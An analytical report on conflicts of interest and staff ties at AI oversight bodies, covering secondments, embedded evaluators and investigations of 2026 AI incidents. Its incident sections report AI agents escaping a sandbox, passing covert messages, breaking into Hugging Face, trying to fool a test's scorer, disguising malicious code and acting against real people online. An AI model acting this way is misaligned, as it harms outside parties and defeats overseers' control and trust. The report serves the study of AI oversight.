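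Jeffrey Merrifield, an NRC commissioner until June 2007, joined the Shaw Group, a company that built nuclear plants, soon after leaving. The inspector general found that in his last months as commissioner he had taken part in decisions that could affect companies where he was seeking work. Prosecutors brought no charges. Dated records let investigators show that his votes and job search overlapped, but not that the search changed how he voted, a question that recusal would have avoided.

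The NRC's independence has since come under pressure from the White House. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulations for White House review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, decide on new reactors within 18 months and reorganise, cutting jobs in some areas and possibly adding them in others. He dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June, and many experienced staff left that year.

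Ho Nieh joined the commission in December 2025 and became chairman the following month. He had directed the NRC's reactor office before moving to Southern Nuclear, which operates plants, so he has gone through the revolving door in both directions. His career has taught him an unusual amount about both sides, but we cannot predict his decisions from it. A president who wanted faster approvals brought about the changes of 2025, and a cooling-off period for officials would not have stopped them.

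### What the international standards ask for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, addresses both organisations and individuals in GSR Part 1, its standard on government and regulation. Under the standard, a regulator must be effectively independent in its safety decisions, be functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it, and have enough money and competent staff. The standard allows regulators to recruit from the companies they regulate but asks for special care, including training that stresses independence. Regulators must also prevent or resolve conflicts of interest.

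INSAG-17, a 2003 report by the IAEA's safety advisers on independence in regulatory decisions, treats technical competence as part of independence. A regulator that cannot check an operator's analysis has to accept it, however strict the regulator's ethics rules are. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 1993 decision fits this description well.

These standards are hard for outsiders to apply because an unwritten understanding between officials and a company is much harder to see than an organisation chart. An IAEA review team visited Japan in 2007 and judged NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency, though it suggested making this clearer in law. At the time, NISA was letting TEPCO delay its earthquake checks.

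### Which conditions also hold for AI

Nuclear regulators' dependence on companies' knowledge has the closest parallel in AI, since AI institutes also rely on developers for facts about training and incidents. An institute would be making the equivalent of the 1993 decision if it let a developer write the explanation of why a risk needed no test. Former developers on the staff could help prevent this, as long as they wrote the institute's own reasons and colleagues checked them.

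AI oversight bodies face a conflict partly like the one inside METI. CAISI's parent department exists to help American business, the European Commission promotes the use of AI as well as supervising developers, and AISI answers to a government that also wants economic growth. Any of the three could face the kind of pressure that NISA did.

The fear of lawsuits over past approvals applies less to AISI and CAISI because they do not license models, although missing a risk could embarrass either of them. Unlike METI, AI institutes do not place retired officials in companies. Their staff mostly find their own jobs, so an evaluator has less reason to protect colleagues' prospects. However, the personal temptation to favor a developer may be larger, given what developers pay.

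Rotation would be harder to copy, even if evaluators worked inside AI developers as inspectors do at nuclear plants. The NRC can move an inspector among more than 50 sites, and American plants already share a good deal of safety information. There are only a handful of AI developers, and they compete with each other, so an evaluator who moved among them would know the secrets of one company while working at its rival.

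## What changes when staff are lent instead of hired?

A secondee from a developer has a job there to return to, whereas an official who hopes to join a developer can't be sure of being hired. Some schemes also let the secondee's shares or pension rights build up during the secondment.

There is no public record of a formal secondment from a frontier developer to AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. An undisclosed one is possible, since AISI's careers page mentions secondments as a way of working there. The EU AI Office is a less likely host because the European Commission borrows experts mainly from national administrations.

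Some official statements could be mistaken for evidence of lending. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Clark (2025) said that AISI's technical talent was "drawn from" Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That phrase could equally describe people who had resigned from those companies. Jade Leung, for instance, was governance lead at OpenAI and left in 2023 to join AISI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

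The British government also signed memoranda of understanding with the same three companies. In a written answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) gave examples of the resulting work, including an Anthropic assistant for the government's website and AISI's joint research with developers. A second answer that month called the memoranda a framework for voluntary collaboration, and neither answer mentions borrowed staff.

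### Borrowed staff and recruits compared

A secondee's loyalty is under different pressure from a recruit's. In the career model set out earlier, strict work could raise or lower an official's chance of an industry job. A secondee starts out almost certain of a job at one company, so strict work can hardly improve those prospects, but a damaging finding about the company could still prevent a promotion. However, a secondee with a firm contractual right to return has less need to please anyone. An institute should therefore read the leave agreement before accepting a secondee.

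Confidentiality is harder to protect with a secondee. A recruit who has resigned from a developer may never go back to industry, but a secondee will return to one on a known date with whatever they have learned. The institute could keep secondees away from new private tests towards the end of their stay, but they would then have less time to do useful work. If a 12-month secondee needs three months to learn the job and loses access for the last three, only six months of full work remain.

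Lending staff is usually faster than hiring them. An engineer may agree to spend a year in government much sooner than they would agree to give up a career and unvested shares, although security vetting takes as long either way. The secondee also arrives with up-to-date knowledge of how a developer works, which a recruit gradually loses. But much of that knowledge belongs to the home company, and the secondee may not be free to share it.

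A loan saves the institute a salary if the company pays it, which helps most when the institute cannot match industry pay. But the institute has to train a replacement every year or two, and it comes to depend on the company's willingness to send one. A recruit who stays for four years does the work of at least two successive secondees and needs training only once.

### The US Tech Force

The nearest current scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025 after pushing out many of the government's own technologists. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) reported that the scheme aimed to hire about 1,000 people at first for two-year jobs, some of them on leave from companies. Most of the publicity was about early-career engineers. A spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government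 to hire technologists* (2026) that the leave arrangement will probably matter more for the 100 or more managers the government wants from its partner companies. Those partners include OpenAI and xAI.

According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, partner companies both nominate employees for temporary service and help create routes into private jobs for people who finish it.

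Company shares were the main legal obstacle. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are shares promised in advance and delivered in instalments as long as the person stays. US law bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, and OPM called the possible loss of these shares an "existential challenge" for the programme.

*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from March 2026, covers people who take unpaid leave from a company for one or two years to work in government. They draw a government salary and formally remain employees of the company. The opinion concluded that they could generally keep receiving previously awarded shares on schedule, because they had earned them before entering government. A new award during government service could break the law, and the department advised companies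 to make any discretionary awards before nominating people. The opinion also considered a company whose "civic leave" kept up health insurance for 13 months but paused retirement contributions.

In the department's example, an employee receives a share award in December 2024 that vests in equal quarterly instalments over three years, and starts a 12-month government job in January 2026. If the award is worth $600,000 (an assumed figure), $200,000 vests before the job starts, $200,000 during it and $200,000 after the employee returns. An employee who resigned to take the same job would normally forfeit the unvested $400,000. An employee on leave keeps it, but would be $40,000 poorer if the company's share price fell by 10 per cent on the first day of the job.

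The opinion rests on assumptions that would fit an AI institute badly. OPM told the department to assume that members would stay out of any matter affecting their home company, and said they would work on separate technology projects rather than in policymaking posts. It also described the typical employer as a large, publicly traded company with a diversified business. The department's lawyers did not work out how the rules would apply to start-up shares.

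An evaluator seconded to CAISI could hardly meet the first condition. Because there are so few large developers, a finding that one company's model is unsafe also affects its rivals. A secondee who recused themselves from everything that affected their home company might have little left to test.

Ethics lawyers raised similar doubts about the Tech Force itself. Richard Painter, who advised the White House under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that giving advice on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in his time. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Fortune (2026) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised guardrails against conflicts of interest. The lawyers were predicting problems, since they spoke before the managers had started work.

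### Accountants and energy staff in government

Older schemes give some idea of what goes wrong. The SEC has long hired professional accounting fellows, many of them from the largest audit firms. They spend about two years in its chief accountant's office, helping to interpret accounting rules, and many then return to their firms. Because they work as temporary SEC staff, the fellowship is not strictly a secondment.

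The research on SEC lawyers described earlier provides little evidence about these fellows, because the lawyers brought cases against particular companies. A fellow helps to interpret rules that apply to every audit firm's clients, so any bias would affect many companies slightly and would not show up as leniency in one case.

In April 2013, the UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accountancy firms for seconding staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law, then using what they had learned to help clients pay less tax. One of its examples was KPMG, whose staff had advised on the patent box, a tax break for profits from inventions. The firm then marketed its help in using the new rules. The firms replied that their secondees supplied technical knowledge and that officials decided policy.

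That defence may be true but may not answer the committee's point. A secondee who does nothing to weaken a tax law can still benefit the home firm by learning why officials drafted each clause as they did. Similarly, a developer's employee who helped an AI institute design its tests could argue for strict tests throughout and still go home knowing which dangers the institute had decided not to look for.

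Another concern is that large companies can spare staff for a year much more easily than small firms or campaign groups can. The Guardian reported in December 2011 that energy companies including EDF Energy, npower and Centrica had placed at least 50 employees in government departments over about four years. The Green MP Caroline Lucas called this corporate capture of policy, though the number of placements can't show whether any decision changed. In AI, a secondment scheme open to everyone would in practice favour the few developers with thousands of employees.

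### Written rules for secondees

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, publishes rules for people who work for it while keeping a role at their home institution. All secondees declare their interests every year. They must not use confidential information from the council in their other role. Minutes record any declared interest and what the council did about it.

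For executive secondees, the council adds safeguards as the work gets closer to a decision about money:

| Level of work | What the secondee may do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Broad strategy, such as the place of AI in a budget bid | Take part | An up-to-date declaration of interests |
| Strategy for one field | Contribute expertise | No part in formal decisions that could benefit, or seem to benefit, the secondee, their institution or their associates |
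| Funding in their area of expertise | Check that documents are clearly worded | Separation from influence and decisions |

An AI institute could adapt the EPSRC scale fairly easily. A secondee might discuss the general research programme and help to build tests, but have no part in judging a particular model. However, the scale ranks broad discussions as the least risky, and the Treasury case suggests otherwise. At an AI institute, those discussions would include which risks to test for, so a secondee from a developer would need tighter limits on taking part in them than EPSRC applies.

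### Evaluators placed inside developers

Lending can also go the other way, with an outside organisation placing staff inside a developer to examine its models and safety practices. Like secondees, these embedded evaluators keep their original employer and expect to return to it. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced all work for nonprofits or private firms, and none is a government official.

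Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Six days later Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

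Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence, including that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

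Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

The companies then argued with evaluators over publication. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cited two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

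Both developers also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival, the same worry an AI institute would have about a secondee. The talks covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. That ban would protect secrets but also stop evaluators from comparing developers side by side.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links them to political pressure after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes others at length.

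| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
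| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors answer to their own organisations, but OpenAI decides much of what they can see. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, can ask for redactions and can refuse more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Paul Christiano sits while also advising CAISI. The published terms do not provide for sending a copy to any government body.

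OpenAI also restricts conversations with its employees. Apollo Research's staff can speak freely only to people the company has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive discussion with others, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, said Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale.

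Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had since fired, called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. His dispute with OpenAI is a reason for some caution, but Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company had also set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

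Secondments create their own career incentives, because an evaluator who spends four months beside a developer's engineers is showing a possible employer what they can do. Like Federal Reserve examiners based inside banks, the evaluator may also come to see problems as their hosts do. A host can also become interested in buying a whole organisation. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

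A six-week visit leaves little time for such loyalties to form, but also little time to learn how a company works. Nuclear regulators address both problems by keeping inspectors at a plant for years and then moving them elsewhere. A government institute could send its own testers to developers on longer postings, and a public body would receive the unredacted findings. The institute would have to refuse the developer's right to approve each visitor, a term Transluce accepted, because the developer could use it to turn away the officials it found most difficult.

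## Do staff ties affect how AI incidents are judged?

No public evidence shows that anyone's past or future job changed the findings of an AI incident investigation. But the investigators of two incidents in the summer of 2026 described how they worked in unusual detail, and their accounts show where a staff tie could influence an investigation. The accounts also reveal conflicts of interest unrelated to anyone's career.

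### Five judgements

After an AI system does something unexpected, someone has to decide whether it counts as an incident, how severe it was, who or what was at fault, whom to warn and what to publish. They may have only a few hours and incomplete logs. A former employee of the developer could help with each decision, but could also misjudge it because of their previous job.

| Judgement | How inside knowledge helps | How a tie could mislead |
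|---|---|---|
| Does it count? | Spotting activity that is abnormal for this kind of test | Accepting it because the old employer always tolerated it |
| How severe was it? | Knowing what else the model could have reached | Looking only at the harm done and ignoring the near miss |
| Who or what was at fault? | Knowing how the developer trains models and sets up tests | Settling too quickly on a misconfigured test |
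| Whom to warn? | Knowing which engineer can shut the system down | Telling friends at the company first and outside victims late |
| What to publish? | Telling real secrets from merely embarrassing facts | Accepting the company's claims of confidentiality |

Ties to a developer can also bias someone against it. A former employee who left on bad terms might see negligence in an ordinary mistake. Even a high severity rating can help a company by making its technology look impressive. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators had questioned whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools.

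### Who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that its agents were probably involved, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

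About three weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI had raised an alert, according to the company's technical report. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cyber test that were using a shared software store to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the store crashed, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, told the store's supplier about the flaw and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came out of the tests that began that day.

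The on-call staff had plenty of inside knowledge, and once they knew that the activity came from a test, it may have alarmed them less than it would have alarmed an outsider. That would be close to cultural capture, although a tired team with too many alerts could have made the same decision. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

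OpenAI investigated the incident itself and used outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let in three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

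- OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of them, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.
- The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the researchers could say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.
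- METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The question OpenAI added was reasonable, and the answer partly supported the company. The test's creators had unintentionally included many tasks that nobody could solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. However, the question also directed attention to a cause outside OpenAI, while the agreement ruled out questions about the company's safeguards. A developer can therefore affect how blame is assigned by shaping the questions, without influencing any investigator.

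The seven questions did not cover severity. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), but stressed that she was not speaking for METR or her fellow investigators.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators get. However, OpenAI gave the team more than it had first agreed to. The original plan was for two days on site, and the team began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and the researchers substantially revised their report as a result.

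### What the investigators declared

Wijk and colleagues declared a tie between organisations. METR needs good working relationships with developers, and the team worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

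This admission is the closest thing on record to evidence that a tie affected how someone judged an AI incident, but it concerns an organisation's need for access rather than anyone's career. It also does not identify the passages that would have read differently, so outsiders cannot tell how much the concern mattered.

The leniency of the AI model used to analyze the incident is better documented than any leniency caused by a researcher's former job. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers caught that error but expected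 that they had missed others.

### Where the accounts differ

The accounts differ most clearly on the agents' motive. Fortune reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report also said they were searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60 per cent were motivated mainly by the scorer, while roughly 30 per cent wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

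The difference affects how worrying the incident looks, because planning to deceive the examiner is arguably worse than looking up the answers. But the disagreement is not sharp. An AI model sorted the motives, and the researchers had no time to check its work closely. The model also classified 89 of the 100 agents as having at least some interest in solutions or records. The researchers focused on the agents' reasoning, which could explain the difference without bias on either side.

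The accounts also cover different periods. OpenAI traced the agents' improvised message boards back to May and described attacks on its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The METR and Redwood team's agreement did not allow it to check either claim, so OpenAI is the public's only source for how long the warning signs lasted.

An interested party appears to have been right on one disputed point. The agents had used computing space that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the customer had left the space open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was intact. Wijk and colleagues also wrote that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. An investigator with a tie to Modal could have reported the same finding and been correct.

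OpenAI's introduction to its technical report names CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood as outside participants, but neither AISI nor CAISI. Others wanted governments to do more. *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), published on 30 July by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for an investigation into whether safeguards and reporting mechanisms had been adequate. METR had agreed the day before to leave safeguards out. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask what the government made of the incident and what reporting rules applied (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

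### AISI as a party to its own incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. Agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and published its account in August as the *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI made all five judgements about an incident it was involved in. It called the incident serious but found no evidence of real-world harm. It attributed the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and partly to its own choices, which included open internet access, some misconfigured instructions and no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Before publishing, it warned GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place. It also contacted other affected parties.

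The numbers show how much room there was for judgement. AISI ran the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. There are at least three fair ways to describe this:

- Mythos 5 took more than eight times as many unsanctioned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.
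- Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

A former Anthropic employee might prefer the last description and a former OpenAI employee the first, without either saying anything false. The comparison by runs is a less neutral compromise than it seems, because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

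AISI also had an interest in blaming the models rather than the set-up, since this would make its work seem more necessary and spare it embarrassment. The report calls what the models did "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". AISI did admit several mistakes, including being too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. It also argued that misconfiguration could not be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. That may well be true, but the argument also served AISI's interests.

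Staff rules cannot resolve this conflict, because everyone at AISI works for the organisation whose mistakes were in question. Recusing former Anthropic employees might even have made it worse, because they would have had a reason to argue that AISI's set-up was to blame, the explanation the institute had most reason to resist.

An outside reviewer is the obvious remedy, and AISI said it intended METR to carry out an independent review, though the two were still settling its scope. But METR lists AISI among its funders and partners. AISI also said it was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies would benefit if the test were blamed. A qualified reviewer with no connection to any of these organisations would be hard to find.

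### What would show that a tie changed a finding

AISI's 30 November letter to the prime minister is little help with this question because it concerns the general direction of AI rather than an incident. The Straits Times reported that De Zoete and Burnikell, while "highly uncertain", believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. This warning suggests that AISI has not absorbed a complacent view from industry. But many technology leaders have expressed similar fears, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* noted, so the letter cannot show whether AISI's judgement is independent of theirs.

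Having different people judge the same incidents would provide better evidence. An institute could give the same old case files to analysts who used to work for a developer and to colleagues who did not, and have each person score the incidents' severity before discussing them. For example, on a ten-point scale, the former employees might give their old company's incidents an average of 5.8, while their colleagues give them 7.0. If the two groups averaged 6.6 and 7.0 on other companies' incidents, the former employees would be 0.4 points more lenient in general and a further 0.8 points more lenient about their old company.

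Even that 0.8 might reflect better knowledge, so the institute would need a later check on who was right, such as reproducing the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's list of what investigators need includes being able to run every model involved. At OpenAI, the team could not run the main model because the company had shut it down and restricted access to it.

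The files would also have to include dismissed alerts to avoid the gap that limits the SEC study. The decision of 27 June is public only because a disaster followed. Records of the redactions a developer requested would help too.

### When the experts are the people with ties

Recusal is simple when an institute has plenty of experts. Suppose it has 12 incident analysts, three of whom recently worked for the developer concerned. Of the 220 possible three-person shifts, 84 (38 per cent) include no former employees of that developer. On the other 62 per cent, at least one analyst would have to step aside.

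Now suppose that only four of the 12 analysts know that developer's systems well, and that three of those four are the former employees. Without recusal, 75 per cent of random shifts would include at least one of the four. If the institute recused the former employees and drew every shift from the nine analysts without ties, only a third of shifts would include the one remaining expert. The institute could put that person on call for every incident involving the developer, but it would have no expert available when they were ill or asleep.

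| Arrangement | Who decides | Access to an expert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recusal | Any three of the 12 | On 75 per cent of shifts | Ties could affect 62 per cent of shifts |
| Full recusal | Three of the nine without ties | On 33 per cent of shifts | Relies on one person's knowledge |
| Advise but not decide | Three of the nine without ties | On every shift, if the experts are on call | The deciders may be unable to check the advice |

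Whether full recusal is worth the loss of expertise depends on how often ties distort judgements. Suppose a shift with an expert misjudges 10 per cent of incidents and a shift without one misjudges 25 per cent. Full recusal would then produce errors in 20 per cent of incidents, compared with about 14 per cent without recusal if ties had no effect. The two arrangements would have equal error rates if ties caused additional errors in 10 per cent of the incidents handled by shifts with a conflicted member.

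These error rates are invented, and the calculation treats all errors alike. Mistakes from ignorance may favour a company or count against it, while mistakes from a staff tie are more likely to favour the same company repeatedly. An institute might reasonably accept a few more random mistakes to avoid that bias.

An oversight body can keep most of the former employees' knowledge by letting them advise but not decide, provided the people deciding can judge the advice. Those people could write down a provisional severity rating before asking the advisers factual questions, then record anything that changed their minds. Asking a former employee what a log entry means is useful, but asking whether something is normal for the developer's models is riskier, because the adviser may end up making the judgement for them. The one expert without a tie would be most useful for checking the answers.

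This compromise suits a past job better than a current financial interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* says that Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. An institute could likewise recuse an analyst who still held the developer's shares, and exclude them from advising as well. Onwurah asked in her letter about Matt Clifford whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford then planned to keep chairing a public research funder while working for Anthropic.

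Urgent decisions need a different rule, because an institute may not have time to assemble a panel without ties. It could let any analyst stop a test or raise an alarm, whatever their history, but require someone without a tie to approve continuing. Continuing needs the stricter check because a mistake there could let an attack spread, while a mistaken stop might lose a day of testing.

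## How do these moves affect trust in a body's independence?

An oversight body is independent if it would have reached the same findings without its staff's ties to developers. It seems independent if outsiders believe it meets that test, but they usually know very little about how it reached a finding. A past job at a developer can make a fair tester look biased, and bias is easy to miss in a tester with no visible ties.

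When people suspect an oversight body of leniency towards a company, they mainly lose trust in its reassuring findings. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A good tester raises the alarm about 90 per cent of dangerous models and, by mistake, about 10 per cent of safe ones. If this tester finds nothing wrong, the minister should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. But if the minister suspects the tester of suppressing half of all alarms about this company, the same result should lower it only to about 20 per cent. With or without this suspicion, an alarm would raise the estimate to about 79 per cent, because suppression would make alarms rarer but no less reliable. These figures are assumptions, but suspicion alone can weaken a reassuring finding, even if the tester has never suppressed anything.

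Different audiences also worry about different things:

| Audience | What a staff tie might make them fear | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The body will protect the company | Published findings and news reports |
| Legislators | Officials approved a conflict of interest in private | Answers and documents they can ask ministers for |
| Rival developers | Their secrets will reach a competitor | How the body treated their own models |
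| Other governments | The findings serve a company or the host country's politics | Their own tests, if they have access to the model |

### Collin Burns and CAISI

In April 2026 the administration pushed Collin Burns out as CAISI's director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign when the White House found out.

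The Commerce Department described it differently. Mitchell reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said, without explaining why, that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Her article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed that claim.

The two accounts disagree mostly about whether Burns had really started, and both could be largely true. Someone can begin work before the paperwork is complete, and "a different direction" could mean away from Anthropic. The surprise about his last job is odd, since it was presumably on his CV. Perhaps the Commerce Department knew about it and the White House did not.

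The objection to Burns may have reflected political hostility to Anthropic more than concern about conflicts of interest. In February Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using its products and called it a "radical left, woke company", according to Mediaite's *Former Trump AI Adviser Torches President’s War on Anthropic*. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, called Hegseth's action "attempted corporate murder". Ball said this two months before Burns's removal. He had no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, and he joined its rival OpenAI that June.

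Industry ties alone don't seem to rule anyone out of an AI role in the Trump administration. Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior AI policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano has stayed on as a CAISI adviser while sitting on the foundation's board.

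But none of those people had the job Burns was going to do. Sacks and Krishnan did not run a testing body, and Christiano has promised to stay out of all model evaluations. A director of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and people with ordinary concerns about conflicts of interest would also focus on the company a director had just left. Hostility to Anthropic probably contributed to the decision, but the public record can't show whether a researcher who had just left Google DeepMind would have kept the job.

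Events in June show why even a fair-minded official might have hesitated to appoint Burns. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's new models, the company said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Fall was in charge of CAISI by then. If the director had recently worked for Anthropic, critics would have had an easy reason to dismiss the finding, however careful the researchers had been. But a damaging finding about Anthropic would have been unusually convincing from an institute led by Burns.

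Legislators' ideas of independence can also depend on which company is involved. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which deals with cyber defence and does not test AI models. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, questioned whether he had the "independence and judgement" for the post, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Taps Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio to Lead CISA* (2026). Her reason was Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. That may be a good case against the nomination, but it concerns Palantir's conduct more than whether LoSapio would favour the company in office. A former Trump official thought LoSapio's experience of managing cyber risk at a large company made him a good fit.

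### CAISI after Burns

Neither of the people who have run CAISI since then came from a frontier developer. Fall had spent most of his career in government and three years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to Bennet. Arvind Raman, the acting head since Fall resigned in July, was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he became director of NIST (2026). The Commerce Department said in July that it could name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, the Associated Press reported.

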